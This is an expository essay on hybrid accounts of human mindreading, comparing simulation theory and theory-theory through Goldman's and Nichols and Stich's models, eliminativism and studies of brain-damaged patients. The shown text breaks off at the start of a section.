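# Hybrid Accounts of Mindreading and the Theory Needed to Correct for Differences Between Minds

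## What is mindreading, and why does it matter whether it rests on a theory?

In philosophy of mind and cognitive science, mindreading means attributing mental states to others and using those states to predict or explain what they do. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997), someone who thinks that Steve wants a banana, and that Steve believes the grocer still has some, can explain why he has just left home, predict where he is going and meet him there. Psychologists often call the same ability "theory of mind" or "mentalizing". Philosophers tend to speak of folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining behaviour by beliefs, desires and similar states. Most of these states are propositional attitudes, which are directed at a proposition, such as believing that it will rain or wanting it to rain.

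Hardly anyone doubts that people are rather good at mindreading, but researchers disagree about how they do it. According to theory-theory, people apply a body of general information about minds, which they mostly hold without being aware of it. According to simulation theory, they mainly reuse their own mental mechanisms as a model of the other person's. Many researchers now prefer a hybrid account, on which mindreading uses both. The dispute matters a good deal to philosophy as well as psychology. One of the best-known arguments that beliefs and desires do not exist begins from the premise that folk psychology is a theory, and simulation theorists deny that premise.

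### Two ways to predict a gift

In what economists call the dictator game, an experimenter gives a stranger 100 tokens, each worth a little money. The stranger can give any number of them to a second stranger and keep the rest. The two will never meet, and the second has no say. Suppose we want to predict how many tokens the first stranger will give. The first stranger is then the target, the person or system whose mental states or behaviour someone wants to predict.

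According to theory-theory, the predictor uses general laws and particular facts about the stranger. *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (Churchland 1981) lists several such laws. The law linking desire and belief to action is roughly that, for any propositions p and q, anyone who wants p, believes that q would secure p, and can make q true will make q true, unless they have a competing desire or see a better way to get p.

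The stranger wants money but also wants not to feel greedy, and believes that giving 20 tokens would ease their conscience at a bearable cost. The predictor therefore expects a gift of about 20. The law alone doesn't give this number, because the amount depends on how strongly the stranger wants each thing. The predictor also needs to know something about what people typically do in such situations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) makes the general point that the core laws need the support of further generalizations about typical behaviour.

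Theory-theorists hold that people know these laws tacitly, so they can use them to guess what a stranger will do without reciting them. Knowledge of grammar works in a similar way. Davies (1994), in *The Mental Simulation Debate*, explains that an adult can tell whether a sentence is grammatical without being able to state the rules, and may even lack the concepts needed to state them. The information doesn't have to take the form of rules, either. Stich and Nichols (1992), in *Folk Psychology*, count as a theory almost any stored body of information about a subject, including one stored in the connection strengths of a network. They have a good reason to define it so broadly. If "theory" covered only sets of sentences, discovering that the brain stores its knowledge of minds in some other format would technically refute theory-theory without supporting simulation theory.

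According to simulation theory, the predictor imagines holding the 100 tokens, with a stranger waiting in another room, and sees what she decides. If she decides to give 25, she predicts 25. The number comes from her own greed and conscience, and she doesn't need to know how strong either is.

Stich and Nichols rejected the simulation account in 1992, but they described its mechanism more fully than its defenders had. Ordinarily, a person's decision-making system takes in her beliefs and desires and produces a decision, which passes to the systems that control movement. In a simulation, the predictor disconnects her decision-making system from those that control movement, so that it runs "off-line". She then gives it pretend inputs, which are imagined beliefs or desires that she may not share. Instead of acting on the resulting decision, she treats it as a prediction of what the target will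 do.

Stich and Nichols also supplied the comparison that most later writers repeat. An engineer who wants to know how a new aircraft will behave at a certain speed can calculate it from the specifications and a textbook of aerodynamics, or build a model and watch it in a wind tunnel. The second method still takes "a bit of theory", they add, because somebody has to decide which properties of the aircraft the model should share. Much of the later trouble for simulation theory starts with this passing remark.

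Imagining a model aircraft in a wind tunnel would not help an engineer who knew nothing about aircraft, because without a real model to watch, the engineer could draw only on stored knowledge. People predicting what other people will do have a real model available, since each of them can use their own mind as one.

### What a simulator does not need to know

Davies dates the present debate to 1986, when Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each published a paper against theory-theory. Gordon began with self-prediction. To predict what she would do if she heard footsteps in the basement, a person imagines hearing them and asks herself what to do now. She reaches an answer much as she would make a real decision, drawing on her actual knowledge that only an intruder could be making the footsteps and her actual view of how awful that would be. Heal's *Replication and Functionalism*, later reprinted in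 a collection (Heal 2003), contrasts two strategies for understanding other people. On the "functional strategy", we look at them as we look at stars or clouds, as complicated objects with hidden insides about which we form hypotheses. Heal thought it much more plausible that we use a "replicative" strategy and recreate the other person's thinking in our own.

Three years later Alvin Goldman put the contrast in the terms that stuck. Some simulations are theory-driven: they unfold correctly only because whoever runs them has a good theory of the thing simulated. Others are process-driven. According to Goldman, in a passage that Davies quotes, a simulation can be accurate without any theory if it meets two conditions:

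1. The process that drives the simulation is the same as the process that drives the target, or relevantly similar to it.
2. The simulation starts from the same states as the target, or from relevantly similar ones.

So if the predictor starts with the stranger's beliefs and desires about the tokens, and her decision-making works the way the stranger's does, she will arrive at the stranger's number even if she knows nothing about how either mind reaches it.

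The two conditions also limit where simulation works, as an example of Churchland's shows. A Martian whose psychology was very unlike ours could still learn the laws of folk psychology, apply them to human behaviour and correctly credit us with beliefs and desires. Churchland takes this to show that knowledge of other minds does not depend on knowledge of one's own. A Martian who had to rely on simulation would do much worse, because the first condition would fail.

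Stich and Nichols saw that this difference allows a test. If people predict by simulation, a quirk in human decision-making should show up in their predictions even when they have never heard of it, because their own minds share it. If people predict from a theory, they should miss whatever the theory leaves out. In one of their cases, an office lottery with one-dollar tickets, some buyers were given a ticket and others picked their own. When the seller later tried to buy the tickets back, the first group asked for $1.96 on average and the second for $8.67. Stich had described the set-up to large undergraduate classes and asked the students what they would do, and almost none of them predicted the gap.

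This counts against the claim that people always simulate, but less strongly than it seems to, because a simulation with poor inputs also goes wrong. Imagining that one has picked a ticket may leave out whatever made the real buyers reluctant to part with theirs.

### The argument that beliefs and desires do not exist

Eliminativism is the view that folk psychology is a false theory and that its beliefs and desires do not exist. The argument for it has three steps:

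1. Folk psychology is a theory, and beliefs and desires are its posits, the things it assumes in order to explain behaviour.
2. The theory is seriously false.
3. So its posits do not exist.

Churchland's main reason for the first step is that people explain and predict each other's behaviour with great success, and that explanation and prediction both require at least rough laws. He compares the laws of folk psychology with those of mechanics. One law of mechanics is that, for any body x, mass m and force f, if x has mass m and suffers net force f, then x accelerates at f/m. One law of folk psychology is that, for any person x and proposition p, if x fears that p, then x wants it to be the case that not-p. The first law generalizes over numbers and uses a relation between them, division, while the second generalizes over propositions and uses the relation of negation. Churchland concludes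 that the two kinds of law have the same structure, and that folk psychology is so plainly a theory that it is a mystery why philosophers were slow to notice.

For the second step, he argues that folk psychology has performed poorly. It explains almost nothing about mental illness, sleep, memory, creative imagination, differences in intelligence or the ability to catch a ball on the run. It has special difficulty with learning, which it treats as the storing and handling of propositional attitudes, because infants must first learn to handle propositional attitudes. It has hardly improved since Sophocles' time, and people now apply it to fewer things, having once used it in earnest to explain the wind, the sea and the moon. He also asks how well it fits with biology and neuroscience, which have made far better progress.

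These failures are not enough to establish the third step. Churchland admits that they do not yet show that folk psychology is false, only that it is superficial and may well be false. Many items on his list are also things that folk psychology was never meant to explain. A theory of why people give away tokens is not false because it does not explain sleep. The charge of stagnation is harder to answer, though a body of lore can stop growing because it is already good enough for daily use.

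The third step does not follow from the second either. People were wrong about the stars for thousands of years, but the stars still existed. Eliminativists therefore need folk psychology to be wrong in the way phlogiston theory was. Chemists once explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston, and when they abandoned the theory, they concluded that phlogiston did not exist. Churchland expects a completed neuroscience to replace folk psychology and lead us to the same conclusion about beliefs and desires.

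### How simulation theory blocks the first step

Most defenders of beliefs and desires dispute the second step. They accept that folk psychology is a theory and argue that it is a good one. Simulation theory offers a defense that does not depend on how good folk psychology is. Stich and Nichols observe that if ordinary prediction uses no theory, there is no theory to be radically false. They compare the move to jujitsu. Eliminativists say that there are no beliefs because folk psychology is a false theory, and simulation theorists reply that the false theory is that people have a tacit folk psychology.

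The reply challenges Churchland's main reason for the first step. He took people's successful predictions as evidence that they know laws, but under Goldman's two conditions a person can predict successfully without knowing any law. A predictor who imagines holding the tokens and decides on 25 has not used a generalization about desire and action, any more than the engineer at the wind tunnel has used an equation of airflow.

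According to *Attitude and image, or, what will simulation theory let us eliminate?*, however, Stich and Ravenscroft argued in 1994 that a simulation account may be consistent with eliminativism. This may be because "theory" can mean two things here. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind* distinguishes the tacit information that guides mindreading from the theory implicit in everyday talk, which the philosopher David Lewis proposed to assemble from platitudes about the causes and effects of mental states. Simulation theory is a claim about what guides mindreading. People who predict by simulation might still all agree that those who want something usually try to get it, and an eliminativist could collect such platitudes and ask whether they are true. Davies adds that someone could predict by simulation and still depend on a tacit theory for her grasp of the concept of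 belief. Simulation theorists have therefore removed Churchland's best reason for the first step, but an eliminativist may find another.

Another worry is that a simulator has a theory without knowing it. Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, imagines a person who can unhook her own heart and feed it pretend inputs to predict what another person's heart will do after three flights of stairs. Heal argues that, on a common definition of tacit knowledge, this person has a tacit theory of hearts, because each working part of the organ shapes her predictions just as a separate axiom would. Stich and Nichols avoid this problem by stipulating that a theory must be stored outside the decision-making system. But even if the simulator does count as having a theory, the eliminativist's argument would get past its first step only to fail at its second, because, as Heal notes, a theory that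 consists of a working specimen seems guaranteed to be true of other specimens, provided they are similar.

That proviso matters because people are not all similar in the relevant ways, and even small children have to deal with the differences. In a well-known experiment, a puppet called Maxi leaves his chocolate in a box, and his mother moves it to a cupboard while he is out. When asked where Maxi will look, five-year-olds say the box, but children of three or four say the cupboard, where they know the chocolate is. To get the answer right by simulating Maxi, a child has to use his belief in place of her own.

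Gordon allowed for this from the start, writing in 1986 that predicting someone else means making "adjustments for relevant differences". Any such change to the inputs or the output of a simulation is a correction. In the token example, the predictor who would give 25 may learn that the stranger is deep in debt, or comes from a place where people expect windfalls to be split evenly. To know how to adjust her prediction, and by how much, she seems to need information about how debt or custom affects what people want and do. That is general information about minds, stored outside her decision-making system, and it could be wrong. If a simulation needs information about how the target differs from the simulator, how far does appealing to simulation still avoid eliminativism?

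## How does Goldman's account combine simulation with theory?

Goldman argued that a simulation can be accurate without any theory, but he accepts that people sometimes use one, and his book *Simulating Minds* (2006) gives theory several roles. Schlosser (2008), in *Review of "Simulating Minds"*, reads the book as defending a hybrid account, on which many acts of mindreading rest on simulation but some may, or even must, also draw on theory. Where people use theory matters for the eliminativist's argument, because that is the only place they rely on something that could turn out to be false.

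Hybrid accounts differ in how much of mindreading they attribute to simulation and how much to theory, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the evidence does not yet settle the question. Some accounts rely mainly on stored information about minds and give simulation a smaller role. George Botterill and Peter Carruthers defended one in 1999, and Nichols and Stich, by then less hostile to simulation, defended another in 2003. Heal, Goldman, and Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft instead give simulation the larger role.

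Heal holds that we can simulate the rational steps in someone's thinking but need theory for other influences on it. If someone wants sushi and believes that calling a certain restaurant will get it, we can predict the call by imagining the same want and belief, because the call follows rationally from them. If someone has taken a drug, we need to know what the drug does to people, because its effects don't come about through reasoning. In the token example, a predictor can rerun the thinking of a stranger who gives less in order to pay off a debt, but not that of a stranger who gives less because of a sleepless night.

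Goldman counts as simulation some processes that involve no reasoning, such as feeling slightly disgusted when you see someone else's disgusted face.

### What counts as a simulation

Under Goldman's 2006 definition, one mental process simulates another if it resembles the other in some significant respect and, in doing so, fulfils one of its own functions. He needed the condition about functions because resemblance is symmetric. If my mental image of a banana resembles Lisa's experience of seeing one, then her experience also resembles my image, but nobody would say that Lisa is simulating me. The condition excludes her experience because only mental images have the function of resembling the other state.

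Susan Hurley objected in 2008 that this definition wrongly counts some theoretical reasoning as simulation. Suppose someone with enormous reasoning powers knows everything about how vision works and constructs an image of a banana from that knowledge alone. The image resembles Lisa's experience and fulfils its function, so it counts as a simulation, even though the reasoner produced it just as theory-theorists describe. Hurley proposed to define simulation by reuse instead. We use the visual system for its primary function when we see, and reuse it when we picture something.

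Goldman replied that reuse is not enough either. Someone who pictures the Golden Gate Bridge is reusing the visual system, but this person is not simulating Lisa's view of a banana. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore combines the two ideas, and Goldman seems to have moved the same way in later work. On the combined definition, a mental state of the predictor simulates a mental state of the target if:

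1. it resembles the target's state in significant respects, and
2. the predictor produces it by reusing the same type of mechanism that the target used to produce theirs.

A predictor who imagines holding the tokens and decides on 25 meets both conditions if the stranger also decides on about 25. If she worked out 25 from generalizations about greed and guilt, she would meet only the first.

"Significant respects" is still vague. Spaulding, in *Simulation Theory*, makes it more precise with a distinction borrowed from Justin Fisher. A calculator that adds 2 and 3 replicates a person's addition only abstractly, because it gets the same answer by a quite different process. A working model rocket replicates a real rocket concretely, and it is useful for prediction only because it reproduces the details. Spaulding argues that simulation theorists should count only concrete replication, because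 abstract replication is everywhere and even theory-theory involves it. Someone using only theory may reason that a friend will go to Friday's party because the friend likes parties and has had a hard week, and may happen to weigh the same things as the friend did.

The function clause also poses a problem. Spaulding borrows a case from William Ramsey in which a baseball fan sees a runner stray too far from first base and predicts that the pitcher will throw there. The fan's reasoning resembles the pitcher's, but only because both are thinking about the game. Similarly, someone who asks herself what a fair gift would be may be thinking about fairness rather than simulating the stranger.

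Spaulding's restriction makes simulation theory more definite but also riskier. If a simulation succeeds only by reproducing the details of the target's thinking, it will fail wherever the predictor's thinking differs from the target's in those details, unless the predictor can correct for the difference.

### Recognizing disgust in a face

Goldman distinguishes low-level simulation, which is automatic, usually unconscious and set off by a stimulus, from high-level simulation, which imagination directs. His model for low-level simulation is mirroring, in which the same brain mechanism becomes active when a person is in a mental state and when they perceive a sign of it in someone else. The idea goes back to the early 1990s, when Giacomo Rizzolatti's group in Parma found cells in macaques' premotor cortex that fired both when a monkey grasped an object and when it watched an experimenter do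 so.

In the best-known study of emotions, Bruno Wicker and colleagues (2003) scanned participants' brains as they watched videos of disgusted faces and again as they inhaled foul smells. The left anterior insula, a region folded deep inside the brain, responded preferentially in both conditions.

Goldman describes what happens next in three stages. Suppose that Lisa sees John's disgusted face:

1. **Simulation.** The sight of his face produces a state of disgust in her.
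2. **Introspection.** She detects this state and classifies it as disgust.
3. **Judgement.** She judges that John is disgusted.

According to Goldman, only the judgement is mindreading, and the earlier stages cause it. Vittorio Gallese and others have argued that Lisa's mirrored disgust already represents John's. This seems too strong, because feeling disgust is different from thinking that John feels it.

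Brain scans can show that mirroring a feeling accompanies recognising it in someone else, but not that the mirroring causes the recognition. Saxe (2009), in *The neural evidence for simulation is weaker than I think you think it is*, argues that simulation theorists have to establish both that people reuse a mechanism for having a mental state when they observe that state in others, and that they base their attributions on what this mechanism produces. She finds plenty of evidence that people reuse the mechanism, but none that they base their attributions on its output.

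Saxe's doubts are clearest in the case of action. In one experiment, monkeys watched a hand reach behind a screen. Some mirror neurons fired if the monkey had seen that there was an object to grasp, but not if the experimenter had been miming. Many people took this to show that the cells register intentions. Saxe points out that the two scenes also differed physically, since only one contained an object. She suggests a better test, in which an actor sees an apple on a table, something then blocks her view, and someone takes the apple away while the monkey watches. When the actor reaches for the apple, any human observer knows that she intends to grasp it. Saxe predicts that the monkey's mirror neurons would not respond, since there is no apple to grasp.

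Mirroring may even come after understanding. Jacob (2008), in *What Do Mirror Neurons Contribute to Human Social Cognition?*, proposes that an observer first represents what the other person intends, and that mirroring then helps predict the person's next movement. Brain scans do not rule this out, and as of 2017 no one had tested whether monkeys become worse at understanding actions when their mirror neurons are disrupted.

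Goldman replies that the best evidence for mirroring comes from emotions, not actions. In 2005 he and Chandra Sripada discussed paired deficits, in which people who feel less of an emotion are also worse at recognizing it in others. Damage to the amygdala, for example, reduces people's fear and makes them worse at recognizing frightened faces, and damage to the insula does the same for disgust. These deficits suggest that recognition doesn't come before the mirrored feeling. If it did, people who lost the ability to feel an emotion should still be able to recognize it in others.

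The evidence about fear is weaker than it looks. Saxe notes that patients with amygdala damage can still recognize fear from posture or the social situation, and can make a frightened face when asked. Researchers found that one of these patients, known as SM, tended not to look at people's eyes. When they told her to look at the eyes, her difficulty recognizing frightened faces disappeared. Goldman acknowledges that where such patients look may explain the whole deficit.

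The evidence about disgust is stronger. People with Huntington's disease, a disorder that gradually destroys brain tissue, have trouble both feeling disgust and recognizing it in faces. Luca Barlassina argued in 2013 that poor perception and ignorance about disgust can't explain this, because these patients keep both their perceptual abilities and their knowledge. But they can also recognize disgust from visual cues other than faces, so Barlassina proposed a hybrid account even for this emotion. Huntington's disease damages more than the mechanism for disgust, so other explanations are possible. Still, mirroring probably helps people recognize disgust in faces, while they recognize it in other ways when there is no face to see.

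Low-level simulation needs little correction, because the target's face supplies the input. If John is disgusted by a cheese that Lisa loves, his expression will still set off disgust in her, even if she knows nothing about his tastes. But a person's face doesn't show how many tokens they are about to give away, so a predictor simulating that decision has to supply the inputs herself.

### Predicting the gift, step by step

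High-level simulation is usually conscious and voluntary, and it can deal with beliefs, desires and decisions. According to Goldman, imagination controls the process and uses other systems as needed, such as the visual system to picture something or the decision-making system to imagine deciding.

There is good evidence for reuse in the case of vision. Picturing things activates some of the brain areas involved in seeing, and patients who ignore the left half of what is in front of them also leave out the left half of scenes they imagine. There is much less direct evidence for propositional attitudes. Simulation theorists mostly argue that reuse of the existing mechanism would have evolved more easily than a second mechanism, and that imagined beliefs behave like real ones. For instance, if I imagine that Rome is in France, and know that people in France speak French, I will then imagine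 that people in Rome speak French.

Goldman infers that the same mechanism controls real and imagined movements of a hand from the fact that the same hemisphere of the brain controls both. Schlosser notes that this doesn't follow. In *Without pretense*, Tooming questions whether the experimental results require pretend beliefs, and whether pretend desires differ in kind from real ones. The second question is serious in the token example, because a predictor who imagines wanting to keep the money may just be noticing that she would like some money.

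Suppose, though, that Goldman is right about the mechanism, and that the predictor has learned that the stranger is deep in debt.

The person simulating the stranger has to choose which beliefs and desires to pretend to have. The stranger may badly want to pay the debt off, or may think it so large that a few tokens make no difference. She can't find out which by running her own decision-making system, because it works on whatever beliefs and desires she gives it. In *Simulating Minds*, Goldman accepts that theory has to guide this choice.

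Schlosser thinks that this concession weakens Goldman's account more than he admits. The inputs to a high-level simulation are beliefs and desires that the predictor has already attributed to the target. Simulation therefore explains how she gets from some of the target's mental states to others, but not how she attributed the first ones. According to theory-theory, she can infer mental states from the target's behaviour and surroundings, so theory may be more basic than simulation.

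Goldman has a partial answer. Simulation theorists say that people by default assume the target is in the same states as they are, and make no adjustments. A predictor who knows nothing about the stranger can bring her own wants to the imagined tokens without inferring anything. But this works only while she has no reason to think that the stranger differs from her. Once she hears about the debt, she needs to know how debt affects people.

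The predictor may have savings, or may have just lost money to a dishonest stranger. She has to keep these facts, and the feelings that go with them, out of the simulation. Quarantine means keeping one's own beliefs and desires out of a simulation when the target does not share them. Goldman argues that people often fail at it, and that the resulting errors support simulation theory.

WBA, a patient with frontal brain damage, shows what happens when this ability breaks down. Dana Samson and colleagues gave him stories in which someone moved an object without a character's knowledge. When WBA knew where the object was, he had trouble saying where the character thought it was. When he didn't know, he could attribute a false belief to the character without difficulty.

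Goldman discusses the patient WBA, but Saxe objects that he leaves out a second group of patients, with damage further back, where the left temporal and parietal lobes meet. These patients failed both kinds of story, although they did well on tests of inhibition. A later experiment showed how WBA differed from one of them, known as PF. A neighbour watches through a window as someone puts a passport in a pizza box. The neighbour leaves, the person swaps the passport for a pair of scissors, and the neighbour comes back and sees the closed box. Asked what the neighbour thinks is in it, WBA nearly always said scissors, which he himself knew to be there, while PF mostly said pizza, going by the look of the box.

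WBA's errors are what one would expect from a simulator who cannot quarantine his own beliefs. But he also failed a range of inhibition tests that did not involve other minds. Theorizers need inhibition too, because someone who applies a theory to the neighbour must set aside what she herself knows about the scissors. PF's errors are harder for Goldman to explain. All these patients could say what was really in the box, so their own beliefs were intact, yet PF could not work out the neighbour's. Saxe concludes that attributing beliefs depends on a mechanism that is not needed for having them. Goldman could reply that this mechanism belongs to the final step, attribution, but then simulation accounts for less of the process.

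The predictor runs her own decision-making mechanism on the pretend inputs and sees what she decides. If she would have given 25 tokens as herself, she might give 15 when she pretends to be in debt. She reaches that number by making the decision herself, without using a generalization that debt lowers gifts by ten tokens. Goldman attributes this part of the process to simulation alone. Her prediction will be right only if debt affects the stranger's decisions about as much as it affects hers.

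The simulator has to classify the resulting state as a decision, not a hope or a guess. Goldman thinks an introspective mechanism does this by responding to the state's neural properties, in effect to which groups of cells are active. Gordon denies that simulators need introspection. Schlosser worries that states of the same type might have different physical structures in different species, or even in different people, in which case it seems odd to tie their classification to particular cells.

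The last step is attribution, in which she judges that the stranger will decide to give 15. If she knows she is more generous than most people, she may lower the number before making this judgment, and she would again be relying on information about people.

### Reasoning back from the gift, and doing without simulation

People also want to explain what others have done. Suppose that the stranger gives away 50 tokens, and the predictor wonders why. The predictor can use what Spaulding calls retrodictive simulation, in which we imagine which mental states could have led us to act as the target did. Projective simulation, which runs forward to a prediction, can then start from those states.

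However, a decision-making system can't work backwards from a decision to the beliefs and desires behind it. Goldman therefore suggests that people generate a hypothesis and test it. The predictor might imagine caring a great deal about equal shares and see whether she would then give 50. She might then imagine wanting to impress the experimenter and check whether that would lead her to give 50.

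The predictor could try endless hypotheses. Perhaps the stranger believes that the number 50 is lucky, or misheard the rules. Hardly anyone would test these, and Goldman grants that theory guides people to the likelier hypotheses. Theory probably also has to help her decide between hypotheses that fit equally well. When she simulates a wish for equal shares and a wish to impress, both might lead her to give 50, so she could not tell from the simulations alone which wish motivated the stranger.

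Sometimes mindreading involves no simulation at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of little Jimmy, who is happy every time he finds a dollar. Anyone who knows this, and knows that he has just found one, can infer without imagining anything that he is happy. Similarly, a predictor who has seen the stranger give exactly 30 tokens in each of five earlier rounds will probably just expect 30 again.

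A simulation theorist can answer that such rules have exceptions, which people spot by imagining themselves in the situation. If Jimmy found the dollar next to an injured man, we would not expect him to be happy, and few of us have a rule about that. Perhaps, then, people use simulation to check for exceptions even when they seem to be applying a rule. But they could equally be using stored knowledge about injuries and sympathy, and the example doesn't decide between the two explanations.

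### How often is "often"?

Goldman allows for mindreading without simulation, so he claims only that people often mindread by simulating. He declines to say how often, and thinks it unreasonable to ask for a precise answer yet: "How often is often? Every Tuesday, Thursday, and Saturday?" The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls his claim empty because it doesn't specify how often.

Goldman's claim that people often simulate is hard to test, because "often" could mean a fifth of cases or four fifths. It also isn't clear how to count the cases. In the gift example, the predictor uses theory to choose the inputs and simulation to get the number, so the same prediction could count as an example of both.

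Currie and Ravenscroft suggest judging how central a capacity is by what happens when people lose it, so simulation is central to mindreading if people who can't simulate are much worse at mindreading. This is a better test, but nobody has said how much worse they would have to be. For example, people with Huntington's disease have trouble recognizing disgust in faces but not in other visual cues, and one could call this a serious loss or a minor one.

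Goldman also gains little by showing only that simulation plays some part in mindreading, since Nichols and Stich accept that, as do many others who think mindreading depends mostly on theory. His more specific claims are a better test of his account, because evidence could count against each of them. For instance, he is committed to the claim that people attribute mental states to others by introspecting their own. If so, introspection should appear before mindreading, both in evolution and in childhood, and some people should be able to introspect normally but not mindread. Carruthers argued in 2009 that there is no evidence of either.

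On Goldman's account, people use theory, such as knowledge of how debt affects what someone wants, to choose the inputs to a simulation. If they could learn this theory from introspection alone, they would be extending knowledge of their own minds to other people, and the account would rest entirely on self-knowledge. If they are born with the theory or learn it by watching others, the account would differ little from one on which people rely mainly on theory and use simulation to support it.

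## How does Nichols and Stich's mixed model divide the work?

Unlike Goldman, Nichols and Stich came to a hybrid account as critics of simulation theory, which they had argued against throughout the 1990s. In *Mindreading* (2003), they accept it for some steps of mindreading but still reject it for others. On their model, people sometimes use their own mental mechanisms to simulate someone else's, and sometimes use mechanisms that rely on rich bodies of information about minds. They argue that some important processes fit neither description.

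The token example needs more detail to cover every part of the model. Suppose the stranger is in debt and has skipped the second page of the instructions, which explains that the other player starts with nothing. The stranger assumes that the other player also has 100 tokens. The predictor has read both pages, knows about the debt, and saw the stranger put the instructions down after page one.

### A place to keep suppositions

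The model represents the mind as a set of boxes, each standing for a component with its own function. Beliefs and desires go in separate boxes because they do different jobs. In *A cognitive theory of pretense* (2000), Nichols and Stich added the Possible World Box to explain pretend play. A child who pretends that an empty cup holds tea must represent the cup as full without believing that it is. On this theory, she keeps that representation in the Possible World Box. It can have the same content as a belief, but it has different effects, so she offers the cup to her teddy bear without expecting anyone to get wet if it tips over.

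Carruthers notes in a review of the book that this amounts to recognizing supposing as a separate attitude, alongside believing and desiring. Nichols and Stich suspect that the box evolved for planning and for working out what would happen if something were true, and was later used for pretend play. Traits that evolved for one purpose often take on another. *Varieties of Off-Line Simulation* (1996), by Nichols, Stich and colleagues, gives the example of the black heron, which flies with its wings but also uses them to shade shallow water so that it can see the fish.

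When someone predicts another person, the Possible World Box holds the world as that person sees it. For the stranger, this is a world in which both players have 100 tokens. The box contains no information about minds, and the predictor could use it just as well to think about what to do if it rains on Saturday.

### Starting from one's own beliefs

The predictor can't list everything the stranger believes, but she doesn't need to, because she assumes by default that the stranger shares her beliefs, for instance that the tokens are worth money and that 100 minus 20 is 80. Stich and Nichols (1995) give an example in *Second Thoughts on Simulation*. To predict who a colleague at Rutgers University would say its president was, they would ask themselves the same question and expect the colleague to give the same answer.

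This default is plausibly neither simulation nor theory, because the predictor doesn't run a mechanism on pretend inputs or consult a theory about what people believe. But she does rely on a little information about the target. When Nichols and colleagues imagine predicting what Bill Clinton would name as the capital of California, they use their own answer because they suppose that he knows state capitals at least as well as they do, which few people would suppose about a toddler.

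The predictor keeps the default until she has a reason to think that the target's belief differs from her own. On this model, a child who says that Maxi will look in the cupboard has failed to override the default. The patient WBA made the same kind of mistake about the pizza box. PF's mistake was different, because if PF had lost only the ability to detect differing beliefs, the default should have produced the answer "scissors", not "pizza". Overriding the default therefore seems to require both noticing that someone's belief differs from one's own and working out what that belief is. PF may have lost only the second ability.

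### Detecting what the stranger sees, believes and wants

The model has three kinds of detection mechanism, for perceptions, for differing beliefs and for desires.

Carruthers explains that to detect what someone perceives, a predictor has to take in where the person is in relation to their surroundings and, for example, track their line of sight. The predictor saw that the stranger never turned to page two, so she concludes that the stranger hasn't seen what is on it. She has used a little information about minds, namely that people see what is in front of their open eyes but not what is hidden.

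To detect a differing belief, she needs a principle linking perception to belief, roughly that people don't believe a fact they have neither perceived nor heard about and can't work out. From this she can infer that the stranger doesn't share her belief about the other player, but not that the stranger believes the other player has 100 tokens. To infer that, she might use a generalization, such as that people expect games to treat the players alike, or she might hear the stranger say that the other player has 100 tokens and rely on people's tendency to say what they believe.

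Working out what someone wants takes even more information. What people say, what they choose and what makes them smile are evidence of their desires. Their situation, such as the stranger's debt, is also evidence, but only to a predictor who knows what to infer from it.

Stich, in *Replies to Critics*, reports that he and Nichols consider several of the mechanisms innate, and that some of these need a fair amount of innate information to work. According to Carruthers, the model still leaves much for children to learn. Either way, the information could be wrong, since even an inborn belief about minds can be useful without being true.

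### Working out what the stranger will do

After detecting the stranger's mistake, the predictor adds "the other player has 100 tokens" to the Possible World Box. This contradicts her own belief that the other player has nothing. New beliefs often contradict old ones in this way. Someone who learns that a friend has moved to Lisbon stops believing that the friend lives round the corner and that they could have dinner together tonight. The predictor uses the same updating mechanism to keep out beliefs that don't fit the supposition, including her belief that the other player will go home with nothing unless the stranger gives something away.

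Her ordinary inference mechanism then derives two conclusions from the supposition and the remaining beliefs. The first is that the other player will finish with at least 100 tokens whatever happens, and the second is that equal shares require no gift. She attributes these conclusions to the stranger. She reuses her own mechanisms for both updating and inference, so she doesn't need to know any generalizations about how people revise their beliefs or do arithmetic.

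Next, the predictor also reuses her own planner, the mechanism people normally use to work out how to get what they want, but she has to supply it with the stranger's goals, which she identified using information about people. The stranger wants money for the debt, would rather not feel greedy, and thinks the other player is already well off, so an obvious plan is to give only a few tokens, say 5.

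The mindreading coordinator manages these parts. It combines what the predictor has detected, the contents of the Possible World Box and the results of inference and planning to produce the belief that the stranger will give about 5 tokens. Unlike inference and planning, the coordinator is specific to mindreading. It is less clear whether it needs information about minds. Suppose the stranger claims to love giving but gave nothing in three earlier rounds. The predictor then has conflicting evidence about the stranger's desires, and knowing how people tend to describe themselves would help her weigh it. If the coordinator does this weighing, it contains some theory.

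### Why inferences and desires get different treatment

Nichols and Stich hold that we predict other people's inferences by simulation but detect their desires by using information. To show why inferences are a good case for simulation, Stich and Nichols imagine a man called Sven, who believes that all Italians like pasta. He meets Maria and learns that she is Italian. Nearly everyone can work out that Sven thinks Maria likes pasta. They might use a tacit theory of how people reason. Or they might feed Sven's two beliefs into their own inference mechanism as pretend beliefs, let it conclude that Maria likes pasta, and attribute this conclusion to Sven without believing it themselves.

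The simulation account is more economical. English speakers can predict very well which sentences other English speakers will find ungrammatical, and the psychologist Paul Harris thought it absurd to suppose that they keep a second copy of English grammar just for this purpose. Stich and Nichols agreed. The point seems even stronger for reasoning, because people draw conclusions about every subject. A theory that could predict all these conclusions would have to duplicate most of what a person's own inference mechanism can do.

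We can't use simulation to discover a person's desires, or the beliefs on which they differ from us, because a simulation needs these as inputs. By running our inference mechanism on Sven's beliefs, we can work out what else he believes, but not that he holds his view of Italians or how he came to hold it.

The office lottery counts against a possible reply from simulation theorists that people detect a desire by imagining the target's situation and noticing what they themselves then want. The students who heard about the lottery seem to have lacked a piece of information about what people want. Nichols and colleagues call a capacity "cognitively penetrable" if it depends in this way on what people know or don't know about the subject. According to *The triumph of a reasonable man* (2004), Stich doubted simulation theory partly because he thought it made wrong predictions about where people's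 interpretations succeed and fail.

Simulation theorists can still blame the students' errors on poor inputs. But if imagining a situation often fails to produce the desire that the real situation would produce, people will need information about desires to predict them correctly.

The case for simulating inferences is also incomplete, because a sufficiently good theory would predict Sven's answer just as well. In 1995 Stich and Nichols called for careful experiments to decide the matter. It would help to find a reasoning mistake that people make themselves and predict that others will make, even though they have never heard of it.

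### How two critics of simulation came to accept it

Stich and Nichols defended theory-theory in 1992, and Stich recalls that they then saw the debate as a battle that one side would win. Their position changed in several steps:

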